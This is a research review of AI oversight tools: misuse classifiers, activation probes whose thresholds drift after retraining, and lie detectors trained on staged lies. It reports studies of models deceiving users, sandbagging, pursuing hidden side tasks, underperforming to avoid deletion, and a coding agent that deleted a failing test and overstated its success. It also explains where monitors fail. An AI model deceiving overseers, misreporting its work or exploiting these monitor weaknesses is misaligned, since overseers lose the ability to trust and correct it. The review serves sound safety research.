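A difference in a misuse classifier's confidence can matter even if its accuracy looks unchanged. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful request a score of 0.95 when a model wrote it and 0.85 when a person did. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags both, but at 0.9 it misses the person's request. Input classifiers are more exposed to this problem because they handle text from both people and models. Output classifiers handle only model-written answers, although a new model may write quite differently from the one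 that generated the classifier's training data. Wu and colleagues did not study misuse, so whether such gaps occur in deployed safeguards is an open question. Their experiment also varied the synthetic share of the classifier's training data, not that of the model whose text it would classify.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a classifier trained on roughly 1.26 million prompts, most of which models generated from a constitution with 46 sets of rules divided into 2,940 narrow topics. The report warns that generated prompts tend to be too tidy and that a classifier can learn "artifacts of generation" instead of the safety rules. To reduce this risk, the developers gave the generator real prompts to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary. For each harmful topic, they also generated a harmless counterpart with much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for help with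 arson might be paired with a prompt about how fire investigators identify accelerants. They applied the same disguises, such as role-play or encoded text, to harmful and harmless prompts so that a disguise alone would not predict the label.

An early version of the classifier learned such a shortcut. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The developers then translated harmless prompts as well, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

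The smaller of the two released models, at 0.8 billion parameters, averaged a false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on seven benchmarks. The developers reviewed many of its errors against their own constitution. They judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that the benchmarks had mislabelled, but that 97% of the false positives were real mistakes. Part of a classifier's measured error can come from differences between its developers' rules and the benchmarks' labels, which regenerating the data won't resolve.

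In the multilingual evaluation, the same model flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and missed 0.3% of harmful ones. It flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, which the developers attribute to limited training coverage. The English figures don't show that the classifier relies on synthetic style, since the two evaluations also differ in their prompts and labels. But a developer relying on the first set of benchmarks would have expected about 4 false alarms per 100 harmless English prompts, and would have seen 22 on the second set.

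## Do probes keep working after the model they read is retrained?

Retraining a model changes the activations a probe reads, even on the same prompt. To measure the effect, researchers fit a probe on one version of an open model, then apply it unchanged to a later version's activations on the same prompts. The probe can become worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones, which lowers AUROC, or its scores can shift so that the original threshold no longer works, which AUROC doesn't detect.

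The evidence comes from ordinary updates and small fine-tuning runs on open models. None of these experiments varied only the share of synthetic data in training.

### A turned direction or a shifted score

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a prompt's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. Retraining can turn the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts while the probe still points the old way. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts score 2.5 higher on average. If the separating direction turns by an angle θ, and activations vary equally in all directions, the gap that the old probe picks up shrinks to 2.5 × cos θ. Then

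AUROC = Φ(2.5 × cos θ / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. AUROC starts at 0.96, drops to 0.81 after a turn of 60 degrees and reaches 0.5, or guessing, at 90 degrees. A new probe fitted on the retrained model would still reach 0.96, because the two classes are as far apart as before.

Retraining can also raise or lower all the scores together. Suppose harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If every score rises by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and the probe flags about 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2, or about 1.53, standard deviations above the mean, and the probe flags about 6.4%.

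The shift also affects harmful prompts. Their mean score is initially 2.5, and about 57% of them reach the threshold. If every score rises by 0.5, the probe catches 75% of them but raises more than three times as many false alarms. If every score falls by 0.5, the true-positive rate drops to 37% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%. AUROC stays at 0.96 after either shift.

Such shifts multiply the false-positive rate by more when the threshold is stricter. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, the same rise of 0.5 gives a false-positive rate of 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target, compared with 3.4 times for the 1% threshold.

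### Fine-tuning damages ranking far more than quantisation

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often model updates damage a probe's ranking of prompts. Duan used two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and probes for four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, and requests that a model should refuse. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Duan trained five versions of each probe at six layers of each model, using a different subset of the data for each version, then froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models. Three of the updates were available for only one model, leaving 2,520 combinations of probe and update, or cells.

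Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so it costs less to run. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The LoRA training covered general instructions, safe refusals or the removal of private data.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
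|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the original weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The two middle rows are nearly identical because they use the same trained weights, stored in two ways. They help check that the retraining caused the damage, but they add little independent evidence. The five probes at each layer also share most of their training data, and there are only two models. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is much too large for these overlaps to explain, but the percentages could be quite different for other models.

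The damage also depended on what the probe detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cells for private data, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. These figures include the quantised models, where drops this large were rare, so more than 80% of the private-data cells for fine-tuned models must have had one.

Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to remove private data, and Duan suggests that this changed the activations the private-data probes read. But training on a behavior doesn't always destabilize the probes for it. Three of the seven updates trained the models on safety and refusals, yet the refusal probes were the most stable. The private-data probes were also the weakest on the original models, with a median AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the refusal probes.

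In most cases, the retrained models still contained the information the probes had detected. New probes that Duan fitted on the updated activations in 42 cells recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. This fits a change in the direction that represents the information much better than a loss of the information itself. In a smaller test of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes reading the model's response and by 0.030 for probes reading the prompt.

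A small loss of AUROC can hide a larger loss at a strict threshold. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. The second figure is noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so the 1% threshold depended on one or two of them.

### A simulation with much larger changes

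In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated updates to a model instead of retraining it. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings from Qwen models (last-token activations scaled to a length of 1), then added random noise to the embeddings. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. A developer who monitored only average confidence could easily underestimate such a failure.

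However, the simulated change was much larger than the paper suggests. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Adding it to an embedding of length 1 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, compared with the paper's figure of about 1 degree.

Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. This is surprising because adding the same vector shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, which should leave AUROC almost unchanged. They acknowledge that real updates may not behave like their simulation. Duan's real updates did far less damage, with a median AUROC loss of 0.057 in the worst group. The simulation is better evidence that broken classifiers can stay confident than that ordinary updates break them.

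### Error rates that move while AUROC stays still

Duan did not measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Shire and Kim did, in 18 tests covering 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their probes detected harmful prompts, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the older version of each model. Five of the tests show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate | AUROC |
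|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

A base model has had only pre-training, while a chat model has also had post-training. In the first row, which has the largest rise, the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a ratio of 17.4 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over many reshuffles of the prompts.) AUROC changed by 0.0058 in the same test, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale.

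If 100,000 requests resembled these test prompts and 100 of them were harmful, the probe would catch about 40 of the 100 and raise about 1,000 false alarms before the Mistral update. After the update, it would catch about 79 but raise about 15,100 false alarms. A review team that could handle the old volume would probably miss many of the additional attacks the probe flagged, because it could not read all the flags.

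The last row shows the more dangerous failure. The probe flagged so few prompts that it missed nearly two thirds of the harmful ones, up from about a quarter. Its false alarms almost disappeared, so users and reviewers would have had less reason to complain. This was the only one of the 18 tests in which the false-positive rate fell by more than half, so it is weak evidence about how often such failures occur.

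The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests, and the true-positive rate rose in all ten. Nine tests started from base models, and in these Shire and Kim gave the chat models plain prompts without their usual formatting. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. In the other nine, the updated models were also chat models but received their normal chat format. The rate at least doubled in two of those and fell by more than half in one. Because the two groups differ in both the kind of update and the prompt format, the experiment can't show that moving from a base model to a chat model causes most of the damage.

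When Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the share flagged at least doubled in five tests, compared with ten at the 1% target. In the five tests that no longer doubled, the share had risen by a factor of only 2.1 to 3.2 at the 1% target. A normal distribution would produce roughly this pattern, because the same shift multiplies a 5% rate by less than it multiplies a 1% rate.

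### Explaining the change with two numbers

To explain these changes, Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores were enough. Their two-moment model takes each harmless prompt's old score, x, and converts it to

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. The share of converted scores at or above the old threshold is the model's estimate of the new false-positive rate. For the normal distribution used earlier, it gives the same 6.4%. But the two-moment model doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, because it keeps the shape of the real old scores and only moves and stretches them.

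Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second group before they had its test scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the two-moment model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for a simpler model that changed only the mean. For example, if the actual false-positive rate had risen sixfold, an estimate between fourfold and ninefold would count.

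Many of these combinations were easy to get right because they barely changed. In the 22 where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model succeeded in 77.3% and the mean-only model in 40.9%. The gap was wider in the first group, where the two-moment model succeeded in 85.8% of the 120 combinations that changed this much and the mean-only model in 26.7%. The spread of scores therefore matters as well as their mean.

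The model estimates the false-positive rate of the updated scores from their own mean and standard deviation, so it can't forecast what an update will do before anyone has run it. Still, its success suggests that stored harmless prompts could reveal much of the damage without new labels.

### Why a small part of the movement matters

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves with LoRA, using either general instructions from the Alpaca dataset or safety data, including the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. After 25 training steps, the worst layer's false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF. Their interpretation is that safety training may have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

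Their measurements show why the two datasets affected scores so differently. At the probe's chosen layer, the average movement of harmless activations was 51 standard deviations with PKU-SafeRLHF and 29 with Alpaca. Most of this movement was at right angles to the probe's direction, so it had no effect on the score. Multiplying each length by the cosine of its angle to the probe's direction gives the movement that did affect the score, which was about 2.1 standard deviations towards "harmful" with PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.04 in the opposite direction with Alpaca.

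Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the subject of the training data probably mattered more here than who wrote it. The error was largest after 25 steps in every run and smaller after 100 or 400, although Shire and Kim had predicted that more training would cause more damage. They made only one run with each dataset, so random differences between runs could account for part of the pattern.

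The same geometry explains why overall similarity between two models is a poor guide to a probe's error rates. The base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 out of a maximum of 1 at every layer on a standard measure of activation similarity, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

### Why the two experiments disagree about ranking

Duan found large AUROC losses in nearly half of the fine-tuned cells, while Shire and Kim found almost none in public updates. Even in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs, the median loss was only about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. Shire and Kim don't explain the difference, but probe design may account for some of it.

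Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over many tokens and chose the layer that worked best before the update. Duan trained on fewer than 600 prompts, read the activations at a single token and reported results for all six layers. A probe that averages over tokens may be less affected by a change at any one of them. More training data could also keep the probe from relying on small, unstable patterns.

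Other results in Shire and Kim's experiment support this explanation. At layers they had not chosen, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106, and by as much as 0.157 with a weaker penalty on large probe weights. For one update of the open model OLMo 2, reading only the last token increased the drop in AUROC to 0.048, close to Duan's threshold for a large drop. Careful design seems to protect a probe's ranking, but the same carefully designed probes had the unstable false-positive rates in the table above. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine tests that started from base models.

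### Which stage of training causes the drift?

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, often followed by preference training on pairs of answers and then reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim measured the stages separately using the public checkpoints of two open model families.

| Training step | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
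| OLMo 2: base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% |
| OLMo 2: supervised to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% |
| OLMo 2: preference training to final model | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% |
| Tulu 3: supervised to preference training | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% |
| Tulu 3: preference training to final model | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% |

Each row uses a new probe and threshold, set on the model before that step. The false-positive rate doubled at the supervised stage of OLMo 2, but the prompt format also changed at that step, from plain text to a chat format. When Shire and Kim read the last token instead of averaging over the user's message, the rate did not double. Whether the supervised stage appears harmful can therefore depend on how the probe reads the prompt.

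*Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026, is the study that most directly follows probes through the training stages of Olmo 3. According to Shire and Kim, it followed two models, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and compared a frozen probe with a newly fitted one at each checkpoint. Most of the gap between the two probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

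Measurements of the direction itself show a similar pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes at successive stages of Olmo training to detect the internal signal that a model is being evaluated. It compared the probes' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was at least 0.998 between the supervised, preference-trained and final reasoning models, but between the base model and these later models it was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 for the 32-billion one. In the normal-distribution example, a cosine of 0.72 would reduce a frozen probe's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.90.

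Post-training can make a property easier to detect, so the gap between a frozen probe and a refitted one can widen even if the frozen probe works as well as before. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes for truth on Olmo 3's base and post-trained versions. The probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions for every number of training labels tested. A frozen probe can therefore keep its old AUROC and still be much worse than a new probe would be, so a developer needs to compare it with both its own earlier performance and a refitted probe.

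None of this shows that synthetic data causes the drift, because supervised fine-tuning changes the prompt format, the task and the weights at once. Even if a high share of the answers in Olmo 3's supervised stage were model-written, finding out whether synthetic data is the cause would still require a matched run on human-written answers.

Most of the material for such a comparison is available. Olmo 3's post-training data are public, and the LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* provides learned harmfulness directions for 39 checkpoints across the training of the 7-billion-parameter model. Someone would still have to write the human answers and retrain the model.

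### Frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning with rewards for code. After a block of distracting words, their probe read which task the prompt had assigned to a particular name. It was not a probe for harm.

A probe frozen on the base model fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4%. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

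86.4 − 71.4 = (86.4 − 79.2) + (79.2 − 71.4) = 7.2 + 7.8 percentage points.

Refitting the probe would have avoided 7.8 points of the drop. The other 7.2 remained even with a new probe, perhaps because the information had become harder to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison doesn't cleanly separate a change in the direction that encodes the information from a loss of the information itself, since a refitted probe is also an imperfect measure of what the activations contain. They also report no clear trend in the accuracy of refitted probes on the same training run, which makes the 7.2-point drop less certain.

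This is some of the closest evidence on synthetic data, because the model was trained on text it had produced. But it covers only one training run, with no matching run on human-written solutions. Retraining can also make information easier to read as well as harder. In the same paper, probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% in OLMo 2's supervised stage, then levelled off in the later stages.

### Probes that carried over

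Some probes still work after a model changes substantially. Shire and Kim describe an experiment by Tsatsos (2026), who fitted linear probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat versions and distilled versions. A distilled model learns to imitate another model's output, so the experiment directly tests the probes on models trained on synthetic data. Tsatsos judged the probes reusable based on their AUROC. The angle between the old and new safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked. This can happen because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

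Even there, the probes at their default threshold flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful when they were run on the distilled models. This is good evidence that a probe's rankings can hold up after a model is trained on another model's output, but not that a developer can keep the old threshold. *The Base Case*, another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, reached much the same conclusion with two open model families, Olmo 3 and Apertus. Rankings held up across post-training, but the false-positive rate drifted from the 5% the threshold was set for. The drift was smaller when the updated model had already been through post-training.

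How well a probe works after retraining can also depend on where it reads the activations, as it did for the authorship probes in *Represented but misread*. In a controlled experiment in that paper, adding 2,000 labelled authorship judgements to otherwise identical fine-tuning data clearly changed the model's answers but had little effect on probes that read activations at the text itself. A probe for a property of the user's prompt may therefore survive retraining better than one that depends on how the model prepares its answer.

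Pre-training offers a longer test, since almost every weight changes over hundreds of thousands of steps. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a given problem. Their best design was a small neural network that read activations from every layer. A probe fitted to Olmo 3 7B after 200,000 steps had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one. A probe fitted after 1.4 million steps scored 0.778 on the final checkpoint, only about 0.03 higher. The results on Apertus were similar.

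The choice of probe mattered a great deal. Another design, which fine-tuned the model with LoRA to make the prediction, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period. The linear probes that Liu and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint they were fitted on, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a good linear probe would last. The probes also predicted success on maths or coding problems rather than harm or deception.

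In another test, Liu and colleagues showed that a probe's AUROC can stay stable even when its scores are far off. They added random noise to the weights of one Olmo 3 checkpoint, which cut its actual success rate from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760. But its average predicted success rate fell from 51.6% to just 45.6%, so the probe missed most of the decline.

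## Do detectors trained on staged lies catch the lies models tell on their own?

A lie detector is an oversight tool that scores the likelihood that a model has said something it believes to be false. It can be a probe, a fine-tuned model or a prompted model. All three need known lies for training, or at least for testing, and researchers have had to stage nearly all of these lies. Their experiments compare lies of different origins in existing open models. None varies the share of synthetic data in the watched model's training, so they show how well a detector works on a new kind of lie, not how often training on synthetic data would produce such lies.

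### Why natural lies are scarce

Models sometimes mislead people without being told to. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a project's integration tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. At that rate, a developer who wanted 2,500 such cases for training would have to search about 125,000 sessions.

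A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and a transcript often gives no sign of what the model believes. Zhang's example is unusually clear because the agent had written in its reasoning that it removed the failing test. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers lack examples of the case they may care about most, a highly capable model that lies strategically to hide its goals.

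Researchers stage lies in several ways. The simplest is to tell a model to lie or to play a dishonest character. They can also give the model a reason to lie and leave the choice to it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, in which agents concealed their failures without being asked to. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to keep a secret and deny it, and they call the result a model organism. Or they can paste a ready-made lie into a transcript and record the model's activations as it processes the text. A pasted lie is off-policy because the model didn't write it, while an instructed lie is on-policy but still staged.

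### A strong early result with a threshold error

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other came from simple role-play. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this performance too weak for a robust defence.

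*Among Us* (2025) reports much the same for a game in which models deceive one another to win. Probes trained on instructions to pretend to be dishonest had AUROCs above 0.95 on deception that arose from the game's goals.

Cooney and colleagues repeated the first study and found an error in how its released code set the threshold. The probe judges a reply by its average token score, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration replies. Correcting the threshold lowered the true-positive rate to 73.2%. The old threshold must therefore have been too low, so the probe had been flagging more than 1% of ordinary replies. The error did not affect the AUROC figures, which depend only on how the probe ranks replies.

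*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of instructed and uninstructed lies. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a true fact, then asked a question about that fact. The "instructed" prompts told the model whether to be honest. The "spontaneous" prompts only gave it an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it had deceived.

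| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 89.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 50%. Both probes detected instructed lies easily. Spontaneous lies were harder to detect, and AUROC on them was about 0.06 lower when the probe was trained on instructed lies. That loss is modest, but the last row shows the best result from several places to train and apply the probe, and a developer with only instructed lies to test on could not have known which place would work best.

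The loss was much larger when the probe also had to name the type of lie. A probe trained on spontaneous lies correctly labelled 93% of spontaneous fabrications and 77% of omissions, compared with 16% and 39% for one trained on instructed lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects obvious ones. The noisier labels on the spontaneous data may also have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting. The study covers only one model, and its "spontaneous" lies come from scenarios that a model wrote to elicit lies.

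### Clues in the text

When a researcher tells a model to lie, the instruction itself affects the model's activations, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction instead of the lie. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested this for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale.

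The researchers also trained model organisms that showed the behaviour without mentioning it. On these, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. Without clues in the text, the sandbagging probe did little better than chance. Natural lies can also leave clues, as the coding agent's reasoning did, but developers can't count on that.

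### Twelve ways to make a model lie

Training detectors on a model's own lies should help if the trouble with staged data is that someone else wrote the lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested this idea. The researchers built 12 settings to elicit on-policy lies from open models and collected about 200,000 labelled examples.

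The researchers asked each question neutrally to learn what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. In a chess setting, the system prompt warned that the model would be deleted if its rating rose above 1,200, and the model chose the weaker of two moves. In another setting, example questions had taught the model that a star marks the right answer. When the star was placed next to a wrong answer, the model chose that answer and justified it without mentioning the star.

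A changed answer counted only as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of the labels. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be its own, 46% changed. In checks of ten examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human on all the sycophancy cases, but only 80% of the factual lies and 70% of the unfaithful explanations.

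Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples per training run. The researchers trained on half the types of lie and tested on both halves. On the types seen in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On unseen types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not improve results on unseen types.

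A detector trained on a model's denials of one kind of ability, in an exercise with ASCII text, also worked in the chess setting, where the model again hid an ability. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface resemblance predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

Some larger models could detect lies without fine-tuning. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt. Models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "did you lie?". These scores may overstate the advantage of large models, because each model seems to have judged its own transcripts, so the lies differed between models, and because in some settings the system prompt openly told the model to lie.

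### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may not have access to what caused its answer. In the star setting, one process might pick the starred answer while another writes a plausible reason for it. The model would then be confabulating, which means giving a false account without the information needed to recognize it as false, and no training could teach it to report information it lacks. The better results from third-person questions fit this explanation, since a judge that reads the transcript does not need access to its own internal processes. But they also fit the simpler explanation that a model playing a role tends to stay in it when addressed directly.

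Some answers labelled as lies may be reflexive. A model with little confidence in its answer may switch when a user disagrees, simply because of how the prompt is worded. A detector trained on such cases would learn to detect agreement with the user instead of lying. The unstable labels for self-sycophancy are the most direct evidence for this explanation.

The context may also change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer might hold the officer's view of a product recall while playing the part, in which case its answer would contradict its neutral one without being a lie. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) gives mixed support for this. When four families of models played a European scholar from 1500, they affirmed 41 to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, up from 3 to 6%, and the scores from truth probes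 shifted in the same direction. But removing the directions that the probes used reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%, so a changed probe score doesn't establish that a changed belief produced the answer.

All three explanations imply that some labels are wrong, and a little arithmetic shows what kind of error could matter. Suppose a detector is perfect, the test is half lies, and a random share e of the labels in each half is wrong. Then

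measured AUROC = 1 − e.

GPT-5 changed 25% of the labels, but that is not the share that remained wrong. If a quarter were still wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.75, close to the 0.70 to 0.75 observed. But the detectors reached 0.95 on seen types with labels from the same process, so random errors can account for only about 5 points on average. If wrong labels caused most of the shortfall, they must have followed patterns that a detector could learn, such as counting every change of answer after a user's hint as a lie.

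### A larger and more varied set of falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result with mostly off-policy data. The team built the FIBS dataset at the research organisation FAR.AI, using 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of sources. The dataset avoids the question of intent by labelling only knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes are false. It also avoids most of the difficulty of establishing what the model believes, because the transcript or common knowledge contradicts the statement. For example, a tool's output might show that a test failed while the model tells the user that it passed.

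About 76% of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a yes or a no. Whether a "yes" is honest depends on whether the earlier answer was truthful, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the word. Another 18% contain on-policy lies from various models, elicited with games, instructions, pressure or disreputable characters. The team also added off-policy examples to these groups so that a probe couldn't rely on who wrote the text. The remaining 6% include very long conversations and misreported tool results. Checking the labels with Claude Fable 5 gave an estimated error rate of 0.74%.

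The team trained four kinds of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers, each reading a single token. The second uses small neural networks instead of linear probes. The third, EFC, summarises how activations vary together across tokens and layers. The largest, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent with tools does an ordinary task. In some of the 700 episodes, the agent was also told to complete a hidden side task. After each tool call, the team inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor given only the agent's actions. On BashArena,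 a second set of environments, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor built on Kimi K3. But the team set each threshold using the honest steps from the same test. The result therefore measures how well the probe separates honest steps from those after the side task began, and a threshold chosen on other data might not give a 1% false-positive rate on this test.

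### Scale, variety and probe size

Probes on all three of the largest models improved as the training data grew from about 3,000 transcripts to the full set of 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. Every sample contained equal numbers from all 28 families, so even the smallest had about 107 transcripts from each. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more data helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Variety may well be why 3,000 FIBS transcripts are not comparable with 3,000 examples of one kind of lie.

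Probe size mattered less consistently. On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.98 for the axial and EFC probes, 0.94 for the small neural networks and 0.89 for the linear probes. A larger probe seems to be a useful precaution, since a developer can't tell beforehand on which models a smaller one will do worse.

These results are in some tension with *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, another 2026 ICML paper. It found that a single improved linear probe raised AUROC by 0.032, whereas matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The choice of instructions for creating the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because it comes from choosing the best probe for each test after seeing the results. However, synthetic tests suggest that a developer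 who knew the type of deception in advance could reach it.

A large probe trained on 28 families might do some of this matching internally, which would reconcile the two findings, but neither study tests that directly. A matched probe is still a sensible choice for a developer who mainly worries about one failure, such as agents that overstate their success, because the developer already knows which probe to use.

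Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that only 5.5% of the FIBS transcripts contain reasoning, which newer models train on heavily, because most of the transcripts come from models that don't write any. They also acknowledge that most of the settings are artificial and fairly simple compared with real deployments. The team still got good results in its tests on reasoning models, but in many of those tests the chat format removed earlier reasoning before the probe read the activations.

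FAR.AI has since released *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic set of agent scenarios in several domains, intended to be more realistic. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes as models get larger. The second use is the more useful check on generalisation, because the FIBS probes were not trained on this data and so could not have learned patterns specific to its generator.

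### Lies that the text does not reveal

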